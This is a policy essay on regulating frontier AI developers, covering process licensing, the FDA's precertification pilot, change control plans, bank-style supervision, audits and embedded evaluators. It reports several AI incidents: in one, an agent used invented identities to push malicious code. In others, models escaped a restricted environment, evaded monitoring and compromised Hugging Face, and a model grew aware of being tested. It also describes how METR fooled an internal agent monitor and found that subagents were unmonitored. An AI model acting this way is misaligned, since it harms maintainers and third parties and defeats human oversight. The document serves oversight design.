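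In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its acceptance, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI tested both models in configurations that were not available to the public, so an approval of the public versions would not have covered them.

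Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but this is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in general. The conditions were unusually permissive, and errors in some instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within its limits. The runs also influenced one another, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

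AISI noticed the unauthorised actions on 28 July, three days after they began, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped the tests within an hour. AISI has since begun to introduce monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen. It also admitted that it had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

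OpenAI reported another incident at Irregular, which was testing OpenAI's models in an environment meant to be isolated. A configuration error let the models reach the public internet. A rule that applied only to developers would not cover incidents at outside evaluators, who often work with a model's safeguards switched off.

Simulations allow comparisons that incident reports don't, because evaluators can run the same situation many times without endangering anyone. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models. Gooding writes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI had described Astra as better at respecting the limits of its tasks. Both accounts may be correct, because a model can behave better in everyday work and worse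 in the situations AISI simulated. A regulator that saw only OpenAI's assessment would have had little reason to test for those attacks.

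## Licensing the developer's process

If a developer changes its models faster than a regulator can review them, the regulator could instead approve the developer's process for building, testing and changing models. This process licence would let the developer release and update models. It would stay valid even if a model changed within days, as long as the developer tested and released the change in the way it had promised. Aviation regulators do something similar when they allow approved design organisations to clear their own minor changes.

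### The case for regulating developers

Several American bills would have applied to AI models above a certain size or to particular uses of AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers instead. Its main example of a rule that became outdated is SB 1047, a Californian bill covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

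Training computation is also hard to count. Legislators would have to decide whether to include the computation that produced the training data, or a run that failed and had to restart. If a model keeps learning while people use it, its training has no clear end. A model above the threshold might help design a more efficient successor that falls below it. Different states would probably settle these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to stay just under the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models would exceed it.

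A rule that named dangerous abilities directly would create a worse incentive, because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for them. Some risks also arise only when models are combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with two models, a capable agent with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might pass its own tests, but together they could be dangerous.

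Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year or plans to in the current one. They expect the list of big spenders to change more slowly than the list of powerful models. A firm might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but American law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one, and regulators would have only a handful of firms to watch.

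Ball and Ramakrishnan left open what these developers should have to do, with options ranging from simple disclosure to oversight as strict as that of nuclear power plants. They therefore make a case for overseeing developers, but not necessarily for licensing them. In one of their examples, a developer reports at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found. Between reports, it must disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a risk of severe harm. This avoids disputes about what counts as a new model, but the developer would still judge what counts as "major". OpenAI expected the effects of its faulty GPT-4o update to be subtle, so it might not have disclosed the update under such a rule.

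A spending threshold can go out of date too. As training becomes more efficient, a firm that spends far less than $1 billion may be able to build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan conceded this and had no very good answer. The problem may arise soon, since some models with published weights have matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models within four to seven months. An international AI agency would also need a second trigger, such as the amount of computing power a developer controls, because salaries and computing prices vary between countries and a government may give a developer computing power for free.

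### What a licence cannot guarantee

A good process can still produce a dangerous model. Suppose a developer makes four dangerous updates a year and its process stops 95% of them. One will reach users about every five years, or about two a year across ten such developers. That may be tolerable if the developer can quickly reverse the update, but not if the harm is permanent. Licensing the process is therefore a poor substitute for checking the most dangerous changes individually.

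A licence can also protect established firms from competition. If it requires a good record, a new company cannot qualify, however careful it is. A threshold of $1 billion spares start-ups, but a growing company would need its first licence just as it began to compete with the largest developers. Regulators could reduce this problem by issuing provisional licences, under which they review more of a newcomer's changes until it has a record.

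### The precertification pilot

The closest trial of a process licence has been in medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps diagnose or treat patients, under a legal framework that dates from 1976. Manufacturers generally have to apply again before they make a significant change to a device. In July 2017 the FDA began a pilot to test whether it could review less of each product if it had already examined the company.

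The FDA chose nine companies for the pilot: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily, according to FDAnews' *FDA Updates Software Precertification Program* (2018). The FDA limited the pilot to nine because a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks the same questions of ten or more companies. A company that passed would get a shorter review of each new product, and perhaps no review of low-risk ones. In return, it would monitor how its products performed in use.

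The FDA examined companies in "excellence appraisals" lasting three or four days. The FDA's 2019 progress report says each team included, at a minimum, experts in software, clinical matters, product review, compliance and business operations. The teams judged the company against five principles, including product quality, patient safety and cybersecurity. Employees demonstrated how they had developed a particular product, showed measurements of whether each step worked, and explained how they used the measurements to make decisions. A traditional audit, by contrast, checks whether staff follow the company's procedures. During the pandemic, the FDA moved much of this work online and found remote appraisals useful but much less thorough.

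The FDA learned more from measurements than from written procedures, according to its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). The agency gathered 250 indicators from the companies, public comments and published research, and sorted them into nine groups, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks. Less mature companies could show that they had followed their procedures, while more mature ones could show that they had used an indicator to improve a product. An AI regulator could similarly ask how often a developer had reversed an update, how long the developer took to notice each fault, and how many "minor" changes had turned out to be important.

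The FDA then tested whether appraisals could replace part of a product review. In the retrospective test, staff extracted the parts of previously reviewed applications that a shorter review would use, added a mock summary of a company appraisal, and asked experienced reviewers whether they could reach a decision. In 2019 the FDA reported that the reviewers generally could. Medtech Insight's *One Small Step For US FDA* (2019) reported that at least one critic still wanted to know whether the program would meet the FDA's own requirements and whether it would give some companies an unfair advantage.

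This was weak evidence for precertification. The FDA based the mock summary on visits to the pilot companies and on public comments, so it did not necessarily describe the company that made the device. The test showed that reviewers felt able to decide with less information, but not that well-run companies make safer devices. The summary's format also caused trouble. Reviewers could use a bare statement that a company had passed, or a detailed report, but a summary with an intermediate amount of detail raised more questions than it answered.

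In the prospective test, the FDA reviewed each new application in the normal way and compared the result with a review based on a shorter package. Only the normal review determined whether the company could sell the device. FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reports that reviewers varied in which of the withheld software documents they needed to reach a comparable result. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Pre-Cert Program Update* pointed out that the FDA had not made clear how many companies, or what types, it had included. The FDA later acknowledged that few devices had been available for the pilot.

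### Why the FDA asked for new powers

The pilot ended in September 2022 without a licensing scheme. The FDA concluded that the approach was impractical under existing law and that a new approach would need legislation.

The difficulty arose partly because the FDA had to use the legal route for devices with no equivalent on the market. When the FDA approves a device this way, the conditions it sets also apply to later equivalents from any manufacturer, so it could not limit conditions designed for the pilot to companies it had appraised. It also could not make the nine companies provide more information than the law already required. They volunteered a good deal, but in forms that were hard to compare.

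New powers would not have solved every problem. The FDA had started the appraisals without fixed criteria, to avoid restricting their design too early, and the results were too vague to support decisions. It also concluded that an appraisal could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. A company with excellent engineers may still make a device that gives wrong diagnoses. The FDA had also not identified a group of low-risk devices for which an appraisal would be enough.

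The same division of labour would suit AI. A regulator could examine once how a developer tracks versions, handles incidents and gives staff the power to stop a release, and then rely on the findings for every model. It would still need separate tests of what each important model can do and how well its safeguards work.

### Approving changes in advance

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a narrower power. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA approves both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, explains what a plan for an AI device should contain:

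- **A description of modifications** lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, how often it expects to make them, and whether software will make them automatically.
- **A modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes the scores the update must achieve.
- **An impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

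The impact assessment must also cover how the changes affect one another and what they do together, according to a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). Boeing's assessment of MCAS and OpenAI's tests of its GPT-4o update both lacked such a check.

The FDA advises manufacturers to limit a plan to a few specific changes that they can test. The device must keep its intended use. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can have the device seized. Company processes still matter, because the FDA must reject a plan for a device in the highest risk class if the manufacturer's quality controls break the rules. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024.

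The FDA uses an invented intensive-care device to illustrate the limits of a plan. The device's software analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided that it still detects instability about as well as the original version, within a set margin. The manufacturer collects more data, retrains the software and runs the agreed tests. False alarms fall significantly and detection stays within the margin. The manufacturer updates the label, tells users, records the change and releases the retrained software without a new application.

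In another scenario, retraining leaves both measures unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the software can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer must apply again.

At least one real device has been through a similar process. The makers of Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity (how reliably it identifies people with and without the disease). The makers tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training, and checked that it performed no worse than the previous version for particular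 groups.

### Why general-purpose models are harder

The intensive care example works because the software performs one task. If it gains the ability to make predictions, the manufacturer can leave that ability unused until the FDA has reviewed it. Users of a general-purpose model may discover a new ability that the developer never advertised or even noticed. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated cyberattack that the earlier version had failed to complete, and a plan for routine improvements would not have included a test for that ability. FDA staff said in the webinar that the guidance covers generative AI but makes no specific recommendations for it.

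Updates to language models also have effects outside their intended subject. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), which examined updates to models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, points out that a medical update could rewrite a tenth of a model's legal answers and still pass an accuracy test if average accuracy stayed the same. It found such changes, which accuracy tests missed, in its two main models and in ten publicly available fine-tuned ones. It proposes that developers declare where an update may change a model's answers, then check whether the changes stay within those limits. A regulator should prefer this check to a test of average accuracy, because a lawyer who relies on the model needs to know that an update for doctors has changed its legal advice.

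Retraining with the same method can also give different results. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that a declared accuracy should describe the training recipe, because one version's score does not describe the next version. A regulator that approves a change plan is approving a recipe for models that do not exist yet, so it needs to know how often the recipe fails.

If a developer retrains a model every week, one attempt in 20 produces an unacceptable model, and tests catch 90% of these, an unacceptable model will reach users about once every four years. If one attempt in five produces an unacceptable model, one will reach users about once a year. The regulator cannot tell these two developers apart unless they report the updates they rejected as well as those they released. The FDA already recommends that manufacturers record failed updates. Such records would also reveal a developer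 that kept retraining until a bad model passed by luck.

A developer can make changes more predictable by limiting what it changes. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes this approach for AI agents that help with lending decisions. The model's weights stay fixed. Only the harness, meaning the instructions and software around the model, can change, and only in ways the developer has listed. The developer can then describe every possible version in advance. These changes might qualify for an exemption in the EU's AI Act, which does not require reassessment for changes the developer specified in its original assessment. The relevant duties for lending systems do not apply until December 2027, so the exemption has not yet been tested on them. Frontier developers are unlikely to accept such tight limits on their models, but they could accept them for filters and standing instructions.

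### A change plan for a frontier model

A plan for a hosted frontier model could cover a good deal of routine work. The table gives an invented example.

| Planned change | Result required before release | When the developer must apply again |
|---|---|---|
| Update a filter against weapons requests | The filter blocks at least as many harmful requests as the approved one, including new kinds of attack | The developer removes the filter or drops a subject from it |
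| Fine-tune the model for customer service or a new language | Scores for dangerous abilities stay within a set margin of the approved model's scores | Any score exceeds the margin, whatever the purpose of the training |
| Rewrite the standing instructions | The model refuses forbidden requests as reliably as the approved version | The new instructions permit a use that the old ones prohibited |
| Connect a tool from an agreed list | The model passes its safety tests with all its tools connected | The tool is not on the list |
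| Allow more computing power per answer | The amount stays below the maximum used in testing | The developer wants to exceed that maximum |

The developer should compare each update with the approved version, not just with the previous one. Suppose the approved filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, and an update passes if its block rate is no more than one percentage point below the previous version's. After 20 weekly updates, the filter could block only 75%, even though every update had passed. The FDA avoids this problem in its intensive care example by comparing the retrained software with the original.

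The rule on fine-tuning offers some protection against unplanned abilities, because the developer must test for every listed danger even when it only meant to improve the model's Portuguese. But this testing cannot detect a danger for which no test exists. The developer should therefore also report unexpected abilities that its staff or users discover, and the regulator should be able to suspend the plan while it investigates.

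A plan could not sensibly cover a new frontier model, or a long training run meant to make an existing model generally more capable. The developer hopes such training will produce abilities it cannot list beforehand, so it cannot say which tests would be enough. Publishing the weights also needs separate approval, because a plan relies on the developer being able to restore an earlier version. Opening a model to the public after only vetted users have had access needs separate approval too.

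Developers should be able to make urgent fixes immediately and finish the tests afterwards. If users are getting past a filter, for example, waiting to tighten it would prolong the danger.

A plan with these limits could still make regulation manageable. If a developer releases 52 updates a year and a review team can handle eight full reviews, the plan has to cover the other 44, or about 85%, for one team to keep up. It is unknown whether frontier developers' updates are routine enough for that.

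### A shared standard and national licences

An international AI agency could set the standard for developers' processes, leave national regulators to license developers, and audit how the regulators do it.

Medical regulation has precedents for a shared standard. Since February 2026, American rules on manufacturers' quality systems have taken most of their requirements from ISO 13485, an international standard. The rules use the 2016 edition, so a process standard can stay useful for a decade while products change. American, Canadian and British regulators also published joint principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. In both cases, each country kept its own power to approve devices.

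An AI standard should set the appraisal criteria in advance, which the FDA's pilot failed to do. It could require developers to compare updates with the approved version, keep records of rejected updates, and prove in a drill that they can restore an earlier version within hours.

National regulators would probably interpret even a clear standard differently, since reviewers within the FDA varied in the information they needed. The agency could test this by sending every regulator the same 20 invented updates and asking which ones need a new application. Wide disagreement would show that the standard was vague, and if one regulator approved almost everything, the agency should look at it more closely. Because the cases are invented, no developer would have to reveal secrets. The agency would still have to examine some real decisions, because a regulator might take more care with the exercise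 than with its daily work.

Agency staff could also join national regulators' appraisals of developers. If each appraisal took five experts four days, as in the FDA's pilot, appraising ten developers twice a year would take 400 working days, about two full-time jobs, not counting preparation and follow-up. The political difficulty of getting foreign experts into the companies would be a bigger obstacle than the staff time.

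The agency would have the most influence if states accepted one another's licences. Developers would then be tempted to seek a licence from the most lenient regulator. If an audit found that a regulator was approving changes without proper evidence, the agency could advise other states to stop accepting that regulator's new licences until it corrected the problem.

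## Continuous access for supervisors and evaluators

A regulator that licenses a developer's process knows how the developer has promised to handle changes. To learn what the developer does day to day, someone needs access between appraisals. Bank and nuclear regulators have had such access for decades, and in 2026 two AI developers gave it to outsiders in short trials.

### Information and discretion

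Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should supervise frontier AI companies much as they supervise banks. Supervisors can obtain confidential information without opening a formal investigation. They read internal documents, sit in on meetings, question employees at any level and follow up when an answer is unclear. They can also choose how to respond, from informal advice to a binding order.

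In Wills's scheme, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports from each developer on its activities, safety measures and test results, and would share good practices among developers. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills would also let them undo a release. Without that power, an official who discovered a change after the developer had released it could do little more than report it.

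Discretion is useful because the most worrying information may not fall under any reporting requirement. Mandatory reports of test results would have revealed nothing alarming about the GPT-4o update that made OpenAI's model flatter users, but a supervisor who regularly talked to the company's expert testers might have heard their doubts before the launch.

Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), reserves supervision for cases where no other form of regulation would work, where the aim matters more than the dangers of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could succeed. He believes frontier AI qualifies, but concedes that supervisors may be arbitrary, too deferential to the industry or too hard on it, that companies may struggle to know how to comply, and that hackers may target the supervisors' files. The third condition, that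 supervision could succeed, is the hardest to judge in advance, and most of the evidence comes from banking.

### What "continuous" means in practice

Large American banks send their supervisors some reports daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly. Supervisors spend most of their time reading these reports, and no bank supervisor watches everything all the time. Computers handle faster data. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American brokers, collects reports of all transactions in US securities markets and automatically searches them for signs of manipulation.

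Automated feeds need a standard format, so they easily miss whatever nobody thought to include. Supervisors therefore also ask unscheduled questions, make spot checks and hold regular meetings with everyone from directors to specialists. A typical question is how a manager became comfortable with a particular decision. Supervisors also periodically examine one subject in depth, following a plan they revise each year. The AI examples in the table are invented.

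| Contact | At a large bank | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent reports | Figures on each line of business and its risks | A weekly list of changes to models, tools and filters |
| Automated feeds | Records of securities transactions | Alerts from the developer's own monitoring of its AI agents |
| Unscheduled questions | A request for the papers behind one decision | The test results behind one update, picked at random |
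| Regular meetings | Conversations with directors and risk managers | Conversations with the people who can stop a release |
| Deep examinations | A close look at the data on one kind of risk | An attempt to reproduce a surprising safety test |

Continuous supervision takes a lot of people per company but not many in total. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, or 120 to 160 altogether. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each of the country's 54 nuclear plants, or at least 108 altogether. Supervising six AI developers with teams the size of the Federal Reserve's would take 90 to 120 people.

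Supervisors don't have to be based on site. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, keeps staff at the largest banks, while British regulators generally do not. Physical presence matters more at a nuclear plant, where an inspector can spot a leaking pipe while walking around. At an AI developer, the main reason for supervisors to work on site is security, because the most sensitive files can then stay in the building.

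### Silicon Valley Bank

Close supervision can find a problem and still fail to stop it. Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology companies, collapsed in March 2023 while the Federal Reserve was supervising it. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision.

The bank's assets had grown from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

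Supervisors noticed both weaknesses. In November 2021 they issued six findings about how the bank planned for a shortage of cash, yet rated it satisfactory in that area. In May 2022 they found serious faults in the board's oversight and in risk management, and in August they lowered the bank's management rating. They had seen problems with its handling of interest rates in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They were planning another downgrade and preparing an enforcement agreement when the bank failed.

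On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on the morning of 10 March. It had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

According to the review, supervisors did not fully recognize how serious the bank's weaknesses became as it grew. Once they saw problems, they spent too long gathering evidence and seeking consensus. Some staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before acting. The review also blamed looser rules and a less assertive approach that Barr's predecessor had promoted. Barr had an interest in that explanation, so it deserves some caution, but the dates of the warnings do not depend on it.

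A delay in fixing a fault can cancel out the benefit of finding it early. In the earlier example, a dangerous change does $100 million of harm a year. If an annual inspection leads to an immediate repair, the change lasts 26 weeks on average and does $50 million of harm. If a standing team notices the change within a week but takes 26 weeks to force a repair, it does about $52 million of harm, and the team costs more than the annual inspection.

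Occasional inspectors would probably have done no better at Silicon Valley Bank, since they would have known less and faced the same pressures. The Federal Reserve's staff felt they had to justify acting. A better remedy than occasional inspection is to decide in advance what happens when a developer ignores a finding, so that officials have to justify waiting. A serious finding could come with a deadline, after which the model would be restricted unless a named official signed an extension.

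The bank's failure also resembles some AI dangers in its timing. It collapsed sixteen months after the first findings about its cash planning, but the run itself took about a day. Similarly, a developer's monitoring may be weak for months before a model exploits the weakness within hours, so supervisors have to act during those months.

### Audits that lapse

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) would rely mainly on private auditors rather than officials. It recommends three kinds of checks. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and security in depth once or twice a year. They would also review training runs, releases and incidents as they happened. Automated monitoring would track the live model's behaviour and settings and raise an alert if they moved outside the certified limits.

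Under the proposal, a certificate would be valid only while its stated conditions held, so a developer could not keep using it for a materially different model. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change. Most certificates stay valid until a set date, as New York's hiring audits do.

The definition of "material" then matters a great deal. If every weekly update suspended the certificate until a six-week review was finished, the developer would never have a valid one, and customers would soon ignore it. If hardly any updates suspended it, the certificate would be as out of date as an ordinary one.

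The paper also defines four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a brief test from a thorough investigation. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | What auditors rely on | What they can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests through an outside interface, and the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
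| 2, moderate | Months | Internal records, interviews and repeats of some of the company's tests | Faults in areas they did not sample, and hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models, continuous monitoring and records of computing use | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampered monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

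When the paper came out in January 2026, auditors could already work at level 1. The paper expected level 2 to be possible by mid-2026. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. The paper recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Extensive continuous monitoring, the part of the proposal that best answers the Monday-and-Friday objection, starts only at level 3 and is therefore among the least ready.

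The levels are still useful because auditors who use them must state the limits of their work. One of the paper's sample conclusions for level 1 is that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A reader can see from this that the auditors had three weeks and did not look for concealment.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has access to a developer's staff, systems and unreleased models, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out terms for such access. Evaluators would see what the developer's own risk assessors see, or what its senior alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as intended, see. They could attack internal safety systems to find weaknesses, interview staff, attend meetings,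 and read incident reports and records of AI agents' work. The developer would grant further requests by default and explain any refusal.

Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. One senior employee would be accountable for the developer's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board and, as the arrangement matured, to a government body.

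The proposal focuses on internal deployment. Evaluators would check whether the developer properly monitors its own AI agents and limits their access, and whether its models stay aligned throughout training and use. Tests of a finished model can miss things that were visible earlier. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be being tested rose from 2% to more than 20%. A model may also learn to stop expressing such thoughts, so the final version can show fewer warning signs than an earlier one.

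METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the first trial in March 2026. One employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Changing one setting made an agent's activity look as though it came from another source, so the monitor ignored it. METR thought this flaw would have been hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. It also found that the monitor did not cover subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task. Anthropic fixed that fault in less than 24 hours.

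The second trial followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a restricted environment during internal testing, evaded monitoring and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay two days but needed six. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from their report, except for an agreed description of its scope and terms.

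These trials are good evidence for deep access but weak evidence for continuous access, because neither was continuous. METR found the faults at Anthropic during a single fixed-length visit, and it might have found as many through similar visits every six months.

The case for staying longer therefore rests mostly on argument. Charnock and colleagues note that developers often change their internal models, tools and permissions, so the findings of any visit soon go out of date. Each new visit also takes time for contracts, vetting and learning the systems. Evaluators who stay can check a month later that a repair still works. Charnock and colleagues also warn that unannounced visits by outsiders are hard to arrange, because visitors need vetting, company laptops and supervision. A resident team already has all of these, so it could make surprise checks more easily.

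Charnock and colleagues accept regular visits, plus extra visits after important events, as a stopgap where evaluators are scarce. A mixed arrangement may be better even in the long run. A small resident team could follow daily changes, and specialists could visit to cover subjects the team does not understand well enough.

Both companies have promised to go further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed it to hosting an outside team with ongoing access and giving the team desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman later promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. These promises are voluntary, so the companies could narrow or withdraw them if an evaluator's findings were inconvenient.

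### The SAFE AI Act

Legislation would make access harder to withdraw. In November 2026, two Democrats and one Republican in the US House of Representatives published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act). The outline includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

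*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or public deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent organisations.

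Testing before internal deployment would close a large gap. It would still be point-in-time approval if the evaluators then moved on to the next model, so the law should also give them the right to keep examining models already in use.

Another weakness is that although the emergency powers would apply almost immediately, most other measures would start only after 18 months. In AISI's simulated cyberattacks, models improved greatly in less than nine months. The rules for evaluators should therefore let them choose the tests, because any list in the statute would be outdated before it took effect.

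For now, American policy relies on the companies. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the September 2026 agreement as a self-regulatory framework. Its six signatories have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The hiring deadline does not guarantee auditors much access, and an auditor working at level 1 would still take most of what the company says on trust.

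### Capture

Regulatory capture happens when overseers come to favour the firms they oversee. Some hope for a well-paid job at the firm, and others absorb its outlook after months of daily contact with its clever and confident staff. Embedded evaluators are highly vulnerable to both pressures, and private evaluators may also depend on the developer for their next contract.

Wills lists several remedies from banking and nuclear power. Regulators can rotate supervisors at least every five years, make them wait several years before joining a firm they supervised, and appoint a devil's advocate. They can give two agencies overlapping responsibilities, so that a firm would have to win over both. They can also examine one subject at several firms at once, which makes it easier to spot a team that has been too lenient.

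Five years is too long for an evaluator to be posted at an AI developer, because the systems they first learned may be gone within a year. But shorter postings lose a larger share of time to learning. If a newcomer needs three months to understand a developer's systems, that takes up 5% of a five-year posting and 25% of a one-year posting. Replacing a few people at a time would at least keep some experienced staff on each team. Charnock et al. suggest having colleagues who do not work at the developer periodically review the team's findings, a safeguard that would take less time than rotation.

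Waiting periods are also hard to set. US law bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from taking paid work at a bank they supervised. A longer ban would protect independence better but would deter many of the few people qualified to evaluate frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a compromise in which people who have recently left a developer could work on narrow technical questions in an audit but could not lead it.

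Payment creates a similar problem. Auditors in other fields often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. An auditor paid equally by six frontier developers, with no other clients, would get about 17% of its income from each. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore says that from level 3 somebody other than the audited company must pay. A regulator could meet that condition by collecting a levy from all large developers. Financial regulators commonly fund themselves through fees on the firms they oversee.

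Government evaluators don't depend on the developer for business, but politicians can pressure them. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). An evaluator whose superiors want a national company to succeed may be as reluctant to publish bad news as one the company pays.

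### Leaks, costs and false reassurance

Evaluators with broad access will learn commercial secrets, some of them by accidentally overhearing conversations. Developers can reduce the risk by giving evaluators company laptops, logging what they open and forbidding them to take copies out of the building. With strict enough rules, an evaluator may be less of a risk than an employee, who may be able to move straight to a competitor. But a developer that controls an evaluator's notes can also control what the evaluator can prove later. To prevent this, an independent third party could hold a sealed copy.

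Courts are a less obvious source of leaks. A court could demand an evaluator's findings, just as a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues worry that this could punish developers that volunteer for scrutiny while protecting those that refuse it. A law requiring all large developers to accept scrutiny would remove the advantage of refusing.

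Employees may also censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to places the evaluators cannot see. Financial firms forbid staff to discuss work on personal messaging services partly for this reason, though staff can still talk privately in person. Whistleblower protection helps because an employee who took part in such a conversation can report it.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If each person cost $300,000 a year, an invented figure, a team of 15 to 20 would cost $4.5 million to $6 million a year, in line with the rough estimate for levels 3 and 4. That is less than 1% of what a developer with a $1 billion annual research budget spends on research. Qualified people are much scarcer than money. At least until more people have trained for the work, every evaluator who moves into a developer's office leaves one fewer to test models before release.

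False reassurance is harder to guard against, because a company can advertise that evaluators visited, whatever they found. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings and disclose only the purpose and dates of the visit. This might persuade more companies to take part, but the public would learn least about the companies with the worst results. An agency should not count a visit with unpublished findings as evidence of safety.

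Evaluators who rely on the developer's tests can also miss what those tests miss. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, although the same version strongly tended to join in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack. An embedded team that only checked whether Anthropic had run its tests correctly would have missed the misalignment too. Evaluators need their own tests and enough computing power to run them.

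### Foreign staff at a national developer

An international AI agency would face all these problems, and its staff would also be foreigners at a company that the host government may consider vital to national security. States admit foreign nuclear inspectors, but only on narrow terms. The IAEA needs a state's consent for each inspector it assigns there, partly so that the state can protect industrial secrets. On routine inspections, inspectors may visit only agreed points within declared facilities, and the state's representatives may accompany them.

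Those terms suit nuclear inspectors better than AI evaluators. An inspector can weigh plutonium without learning how to build a better reactor, but an evaluator with employee-like access reads about training methods, failed experiments and security weaknesses, all of which a rival state would want to know about. Export controls may make it illegal to show some of this to foreign nationals.

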